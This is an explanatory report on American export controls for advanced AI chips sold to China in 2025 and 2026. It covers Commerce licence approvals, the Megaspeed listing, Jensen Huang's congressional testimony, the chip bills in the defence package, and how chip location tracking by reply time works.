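Khawam estimated that the volume limit in the January rule allowed nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, so Commerce had approved close to the maximum within about five months of publishing the rule. At 15,832 TPP each, Tencent's 150,000 chips would give it almost 200 times the amount of computing power that now requires a licence when a Chinese company rents it abroad. The government was closing the route through Malaysia while its licences allowed far larger sales directly to China.

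Far fewer chips had arrived, and several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia said it had since stopped shipping the chip to China. Commerce defended its approvals by pointing to the security conditions in the January rule. It did not say how it had judged the risk of selling to companies on the Pentagon's list, and the committee published figures but not the officials' reasoning.

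### Seven names on the Entity List

On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for any licence. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive the same day. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but it didn't claim that they had diverted any. The Justice Department has announced no charges against Megaspeed.

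One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Reuters. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its rights. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country did not want companies to use it to get around American controls, and that Singapore's own investigation was continuing. Singapore had earlier held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while it asked Washington to help trace servers, and two people familiar with the case told reporters it got little help.

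McGuire said the listing would have "ZERO effect" on Megaspeed's access to AI chips, HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports. He argued that Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, and that an Entity List entry covers foreign-made goods only if they already fall under American export law. BIS can extend an entry to more foreign-made goods, as it did for Huawei in May 2020, but it did not do so for Megaspeed.

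McGuire probably overstated the problem. BIS kept a separate provision that brings advanced AI chips under American law wherever a factory makes them, and the rule of 16 November had just required licences to send such chips to all three countries where the seven companies are based. The listing therefore added less than the headlines suggested. For the best chips, it mainly changed case-by-case review into a presumption of denial. It mattered more for less advanced equipment and as a public warning to other suppliers.

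### What the pressure changed

Pressure clearly affected the timing. Officials had reportedly been asking for the listing for about a year, and it came 10 days after Bessent's interview. Press reports in October 2025 had made much the same allegation about diversion, but no listing followed. The new elements in November 2026 were an affair, a suspected spy, a famous executive's resignation and a cabinet member's criticism on television. None of these was new evidence that chips had reached China. Kuran and Sunstein would expect a vivid story to prompt action where a dry one had not, although the officials who had wanted the listing earlier had presumably seen intelligence that the public hadn't.

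The substance changed less:

| Question | Before the scandal | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad | Largely unrestricted in practice | Licence needed above 12 million TPP |
| Megaspeed | Not on the Entity List | Listed |
| DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and other flagged companies | Not on the Entity List | Not among the seven names |
| H200 sales to China | Case-by-case review | Case-by-case review |

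Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee, had asked Lutnick on 12 November to act against CXMT, but Commerce did not list it in that round. Commerce acted against the company in the news and left alone the Chinese companies whose listing would have annoyed Beijing more. Still, BIS released the remote-access rule while Trump and Xi were holding talks around a summit of Pacific countries. The administration apparently now feared looking weak at home more than it feared trade tension.

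Control over the decisions also shifted, at least for a time. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, while the listing went through the usual committee, chaired by Commerce. The case resembles Toshiba's, in which private warnings had little effect on Japan until newspapers covered the story, except that this time the officials who held out were in Washington.

### Huang before Congress

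In 2025, House Democrats couldn't get any Republican to support calling Huang to testify, but Republican chairs questioned him twice in the first week of December 2026. Republicans had less reason to protect the administration by then, since Democrats had won the Senate and Elizabeth Warren was due to take over the Banking Committee in January.

Huang met with two House committees in a closed session on 1 December. Mast afterward complained of "a willful blindness" and said Huang had repeatedly answered that he didn't know or couldn't recall. Teter testified the next day, and lawmakers said he contradicted Huang, though the public can't compare the two accounts without a transcript. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), the Justice Department had sent Nvidia subpoenas about chip smuggling, and a person familiar with the matter said prosecutors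 did not view the company as a target.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing on 3 December, according to the committee's official notice, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. Senators therefore heard about diversion from the seller and not from BIS's engineers, customs investigators or anyone who had inspected a data centre. Tim Scott, the Republican chair, called for "a quest for facts, not a witch hunt" but also declared at the outset that national security had been jeopardised (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

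Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive information. He had testified that their relationship lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, overlapping with Commerce's inquiry and Nvidia's decision to stop selling to her company. He also told senators that Nvidia would require customers to use software that tracks its chips. The software would help officials locate a chip, but not identify who is renting it.

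Senators also asked how Huang got his job back. Huang said Trump had called him twice after he resigned, to ask about his family, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Trump had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him, and Vice President JD Vance had phoned the board with the same request. Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, but Huang said he did not think Trump expected anything in return. Huang had kept his access to Trump even at the height of the scandal, and such access had preceded each loosening of the chip controls in 2025.

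Republican senators said on 1 December that Lutnick had refused to attend a hearing planned for 10 December. Semafor reported that the White House had told him not to appear, which the White House denied. The committee then announced a closed session, and Lutnick replied on social media that he would come to a public one on 17 December. CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* reported that, after Huang's testimony, the committee approved by voice vote a motion from Republican Thom Tillis letting Scott subpoena Lutnick if he doesn't appear. The senators want him to explain why his department waited so long to list Megaspeed, which the joint statement of 17 November did not address.

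## 2025 to December 2026: Congress writes chip controls into the defence bill

Senator Tim Scott agreed to let three bills on chip exports into the annual defence bill just before he opened the hearing with Jensen Huang on 3 December 2026. Eastland, citing people who described private talks, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had kept a milder chip measure out of that year's bill.

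### The GAIN AI Act

That milder measure, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed it, and the Senate passed it in 2025. According to Khawam, House and Senate negotiators then dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, links its removal to a meeting between Huang and President Trump.

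Although the bill failed, BIS adopted part of the idea in January 2026, when it opened the way for H200 sales and required exporters to certify that the sales would not delay American orders. BIS can drop that condition on its own, while repealing the act would have required a vote in Congress.

At the hearing, Huang told senators that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks reminded him that he had called the GAIN AI Act "detrimental" to the country. Huang said he didn't recall that, though according to Eastland he had said it to reporters at the Capitol a year earlier.

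### Forty-two votes to two

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. The bill's official text, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 6875* (2025), lists six co-sponsors, all Republicans. Mast wanted Congress to review chip sales to adversaries the way it reviews large arms sales. The draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

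David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill. When somebody on social media called it an assault on presidential authority, he replied "Correct." But the administration gave Mast technical help with a change that let the administration add countries to the list, Axios reported in *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*.

A few days before the committee voted, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill over two days. Khawam describes posts that shared phrases and a typo, a lower-case L in place of the I in "AI". Some claimed that the bill would let Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, approve chip sales to China, although it gave Congress no power to approve anything. The publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns, but it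 didn't identify who paid for this one. Mast blamed Nvidia, which has not confirmed any connection.

The campaign changed few votes. On 21 January 2026 the committee approved the bill by 42 to 2, with one member voting present. The bill next had to pass the House, where Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, had taken no position on it. Senators introduced a companion bill on 30 April, with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026).

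### The 30-day review

The details below come from the version in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast offered in June 2026 as an addition to the House defence bill. The final text may differ.

Commerce would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving a licence to sell advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to a company based in one of those countries. The wait would be 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, when members are often away. Each notice would have to include the application, the buyer, the number of chips and the licence conditions.

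To block the sale, both chambers would have to pass a joint resolution and the president would have to sign it. If he vetoed it, two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber would have to vote to override him. Congress would have to finish all of this within the 30 days. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide on a veto, which would leave Congress less than three weeks for its own votes.

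The November 2026 election left Democrats with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to vote against Trump. Many Republicans support reviewing chip sales, but it is harder for them to vote to overturn a particular decision by their own president. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way.

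Commerce would have more trouble with the certifications that must accompany each notice. BIS would have to certify that the government has no information indicating that the buyer supports or will support the Chinese military or intelligence services, directly or indirectly. It could hardly certify this for Tencent, Alibaba or any other buyer that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military.

BIS would also have to certify that a sale did not harm the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. Suppose the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and a sale raises China's total by half. The ratio falls from 10:1 to about 6.7:1. Read strictly, this condition could rule out any large sale. Officials might read it more loosely, but whoever signed the certification would take the blame if that later looked careless.

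Commerce would have to send Congress its supporting analysis and a technical assessment of the sale's effect on American leadership in AI. If the Director of National Intelligence disagreed, Congress would also get the Director's assessment. Congressional committees currently have no right to such explanations.

### Chips that Commerce would have to refuse

Commerce would have to refuse every application for a second, stronger group of chips. This group includes any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a density of about 19, so it falls just outside the group, and applications for it would go to Congress for review. Commerce would have to refuse applications for the B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of 36,000.

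Mast also tried to stop companies from designing chips to fit under the limits, as Nvidia had done with the A800 and the H20. For a chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban would start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for dense chips. Commerce could still license the H200, but it would have to refuse a licence for a new Nvidia chip launched in 2027 with the same speed.

Whether a chip needs review depends partly on its memory speed, which BIS left out of its 2023 test. The H20 has too little processing power to need review on that basis, but it reads 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, above the limit of 1,400. The ban on new chips doesn't depend on memory speed, so Nvidia could design another chip like the H20, with weak processors and fast memory, and ask for a licence to sell it.

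In January 2026 the press described the ban as lasting two years, and in December as lasting at least 18 months. The June text sets no end date for the ban. It bars BIS from changing the technical limits until 24 months after the Commerce Secretary sends Congress a strategy for competing with China in AI. After that, BIS could raise the limits if it certified that the change would not harm national security, consulted the two committees and won a majority vote in the Operating Committee, where the chair normally decides alone.

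If the 18 months in the final deal refer to the same freeze, the cut from 24 months could let Trump's officials raise the limits before he leaves office. If the strategy reaches Congress on 1 March 2027, for example, an 18-month freeze would end in September 2028, while he is still in office, whereas a 24-month freeze would end in March 2029, after he leaves.

The June text would also cancel every existing licence for these chips, including the approvals the House committee disclosed in November, which cover more than 879,000 chips. BIS would then have to reject new applications within one business day until two weeks after it delivered the strategy. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, but a department that wanted to allow sales would have a reason to write it quickly.

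Officials would have to address two questions on which Sacks and his critics had disagreed: how many AI chips China can make, and whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American ones. Trump approved the H200 without publishing an answer to either.

### How three bills got into one package

Banks announced on 14 July 2026 that the AI OVERWATCH Act would go into the Senate's defence bill, and presented it as writing Trump's own restrictions into law (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). This was partly true, since Trump had kept Blackwell chips from China, but the act would also constrain his H200 sales. According to a press report that Banks's office reposted the next day, the same amendment included the Chip Security and MATCH acts (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

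On the day of Banks's announcement, a Senate motion to begin debate failed by 50 votes to 46 because Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the level of spending. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reported that the House bill contained no comparable chip provisions. In late November the chip provisions were still only in a proposed Senate amendment, so the decision passed to a few leaders and committee chairs negotiating in private.

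The Megaspeed scandal made those leaders more willing to act. The Business Times reported that in November the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called new limits highly probable. On 23 November Nvidia reinstated Huang, and the same day the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the reinstatement as a reason to act. Republicans also had a deadline, because Democrats would control both chambers from January and could write stricter terms.

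Opponents argued for leaving chip controls out of the defence bill. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) called for a bill that would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

Eastland's sources said the negotiators had made minimal changes to the three bills and expected to publish the package within days. She reported that neither chamber had voted on it yet. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

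| Bill | Main provision | Status in the early December reports |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers serve American buyers first | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress reviews H200-class sales, and Commerce refuses Blackwell-class ones | In the agreed package |
| Chip Security Act | Exported chips need location tracking or stock monitoring | In the agreed package |
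| MATCH Act | Allies restrict chipmaking tools, or Washington does it for them | In the agreed package, with one provision softened |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce may license the remote use of chips | Passed by the House, not among the three agreed bills |

### Toolmakers and rented chips

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, which China buys largely from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. It would first give American officials a set period to negotiate matching controls with allied governments. If the talks failed, the administration would apply American controls to the foreign companies directly. This would cover a case like 2022, when no ally joined the American controls at the start.

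The negotiators softened the provision on servicing. An earlier version would have barred toolmakers from maintaining restricted machines already in China, which need regular repairs and spare parts. The agreed version allows this work with American permission. ASML had a good deal at stake, since it expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026. The change also returns the decision to Commerce, whose handling of licences had made many members want a law.

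The Remote Access Security Act addresses doubts about whether BIS may regulate rented computing power, as it did in its 16 November rule. It would let Commerce require a licence for remote access itself if the department found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, Kasanmascheff explains. Nvidia said on 30 November that it supported legislation to authorise the new restrictions. The act concerns equipment, so it would not clearly settle whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had the power to restrict Anthropic's models in June.

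The House had already passed the act, but the leaders reportedly did not add it to the package. Instead, the AI OVERWATCH Act now includes provisions against remote access that Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had supported.

### Lobbying and public opinion

Banks told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. Companies that lobby Congress must file quarterly disclosures, but these list total spending and subjects without dividing the money between bills, so they would not show how much Nvidia spent against this one. The disclosure law also largely leaves out paid campaigns aimed at the public, such as the influencers' posts, and does not require a chief executive who spends little of his time lobbying to register.

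Nvidia and AMD kept lobbying after the Senate amendment appeared. In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that they were asking the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions. Nvidia had less at stake this time because, by late November, it had stopped selling H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue from there, although it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the quarter that ended in October.

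The bills also had organised supporters. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gave Republicans on Mast's committee a fact sheet answering objections before they voted. Rocco announced the group's endorsement of all three bills in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. The conservative groups American Compass and FDD Action also backed the AI OVERWATCH Act. Some AI developers favoured limits on chip sales, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want the chips, so his commercial interest is opposed to Nvidia's.

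Public opinion is harder to connect to the bills. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. The Quinnipiac poll reported in September found strong support for stricter limits on AI. Neither result concerned selling chips to China, and a voter worried about a data centre's electricity use might have no opinion on the H200. The polls gave members a reason to look tough on AI companies in general, but the timing of the leaders' statements suggests they were responding more to the scandal.

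### Finding a chip by its reply time

Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would require exported AI chips to have a means of tracking their location or monitoring a company's stock of chips, so that officials could detect diversion. An industry group that included Nvidia had said that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible.

One method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a smuggler can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

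The method works only if each chip signs its answers with a secret key, because otherwise a cheap computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. A chip that its owner has disconnected doesn't answer, so an inspector has to go and look. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, the Georgetown think tank, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not central Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait. CSET is independent of Nvidia, though several former CSET staff worked on chip controls in the Biden White House.

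Nvidia had introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. The tool uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's closed session with House members, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. BIS could then check locations during its inspections, and Nvidia would inspect some sites itself.

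The announcement undermines the claim that tracking might be impossible. It doesn't show that tracking works against a determined smuggler, because nobody has published an independent test of whether the tool resists tampering. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 150,000 H200-class chips that Commerce had approved for Tencent alone. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company specified no penalty for refusing.

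A legal requirement could fill those gaps by setting a date and a penalty and covering other manufacturers and customers. But because the Chip Security Act reportedly accepts either location tracking or stock monitoring, Commerce could settle for a weaker system in which companies mostly report on themselves. Much will depend on the standard BIS writes afterwards.

### The argument over congressional review

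Supporters of the review say advanced chips deserve the same care as large arms sales. FDD Action (2026) adds that American companies should not have to wait for chips behind customers in countries of concern. Sacks's objection about presidential authority is legally weak. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and the president controls exports only because Congress delegated that power to him.

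It is stronger as an argument about diplomacy. Trump used chip sales in his dealings with Xi Jinping, and a president who must first notify Congress can't promise a quick sale. A ban would stop the president from offering Blackwell chips at all. The restriction could also help a negotiator, since Beijing has less reason to press for something the president has no power to give. Khawam points out that with review alone, a president could quietly withdraw a sale after learning that Congress objected.

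The review would also slow licensing. BIS took 62 days on average to decide an application in 2025, and another 30 days would increase that by about half. For sales to China, the delay seems a modest drawback. The June text would speed up other sales by exempting approved American cloud companies from some licence requirements abroad.

Lack of expertise is a more serious problem. Committee staff would have 30 days to judge a chip, a buyer and a set of safeguards that specialists at four departments had already disputed. Khawam doubts that the confidential early talks that precede arms sales would carry over to chips. Without them, members would have to vote on incomplete information or let the sale go ahead.

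Khawam worries mainly that Congress would keep the ban after the reasons for it had faded. He would rather have Congress review frontier chips too, with no emergency exception for the president. Supporters of a ban answer that a review can't stop a president who is willing to veto, and the record of arms sales supports them. The freeze on the limits also makes this ban less rigid than the satellite law of 1998, which never let the president loosen the control.

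Huang objects that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. Beijing had already discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 and delayed their H200 orders, so Huawei would have had some of that protection whatever Congress did.

The review's most certain effect would be to inform Congress of chip sales before they are approved. In November 2026, the House committee published the approvals of chip sales to China, at least five months after Commerce had granted them. Under the June text, both committees would have received the buyers' names and the quantities at least 30 days before approval, and any member who introduced a resolution against a sale could have included those details.
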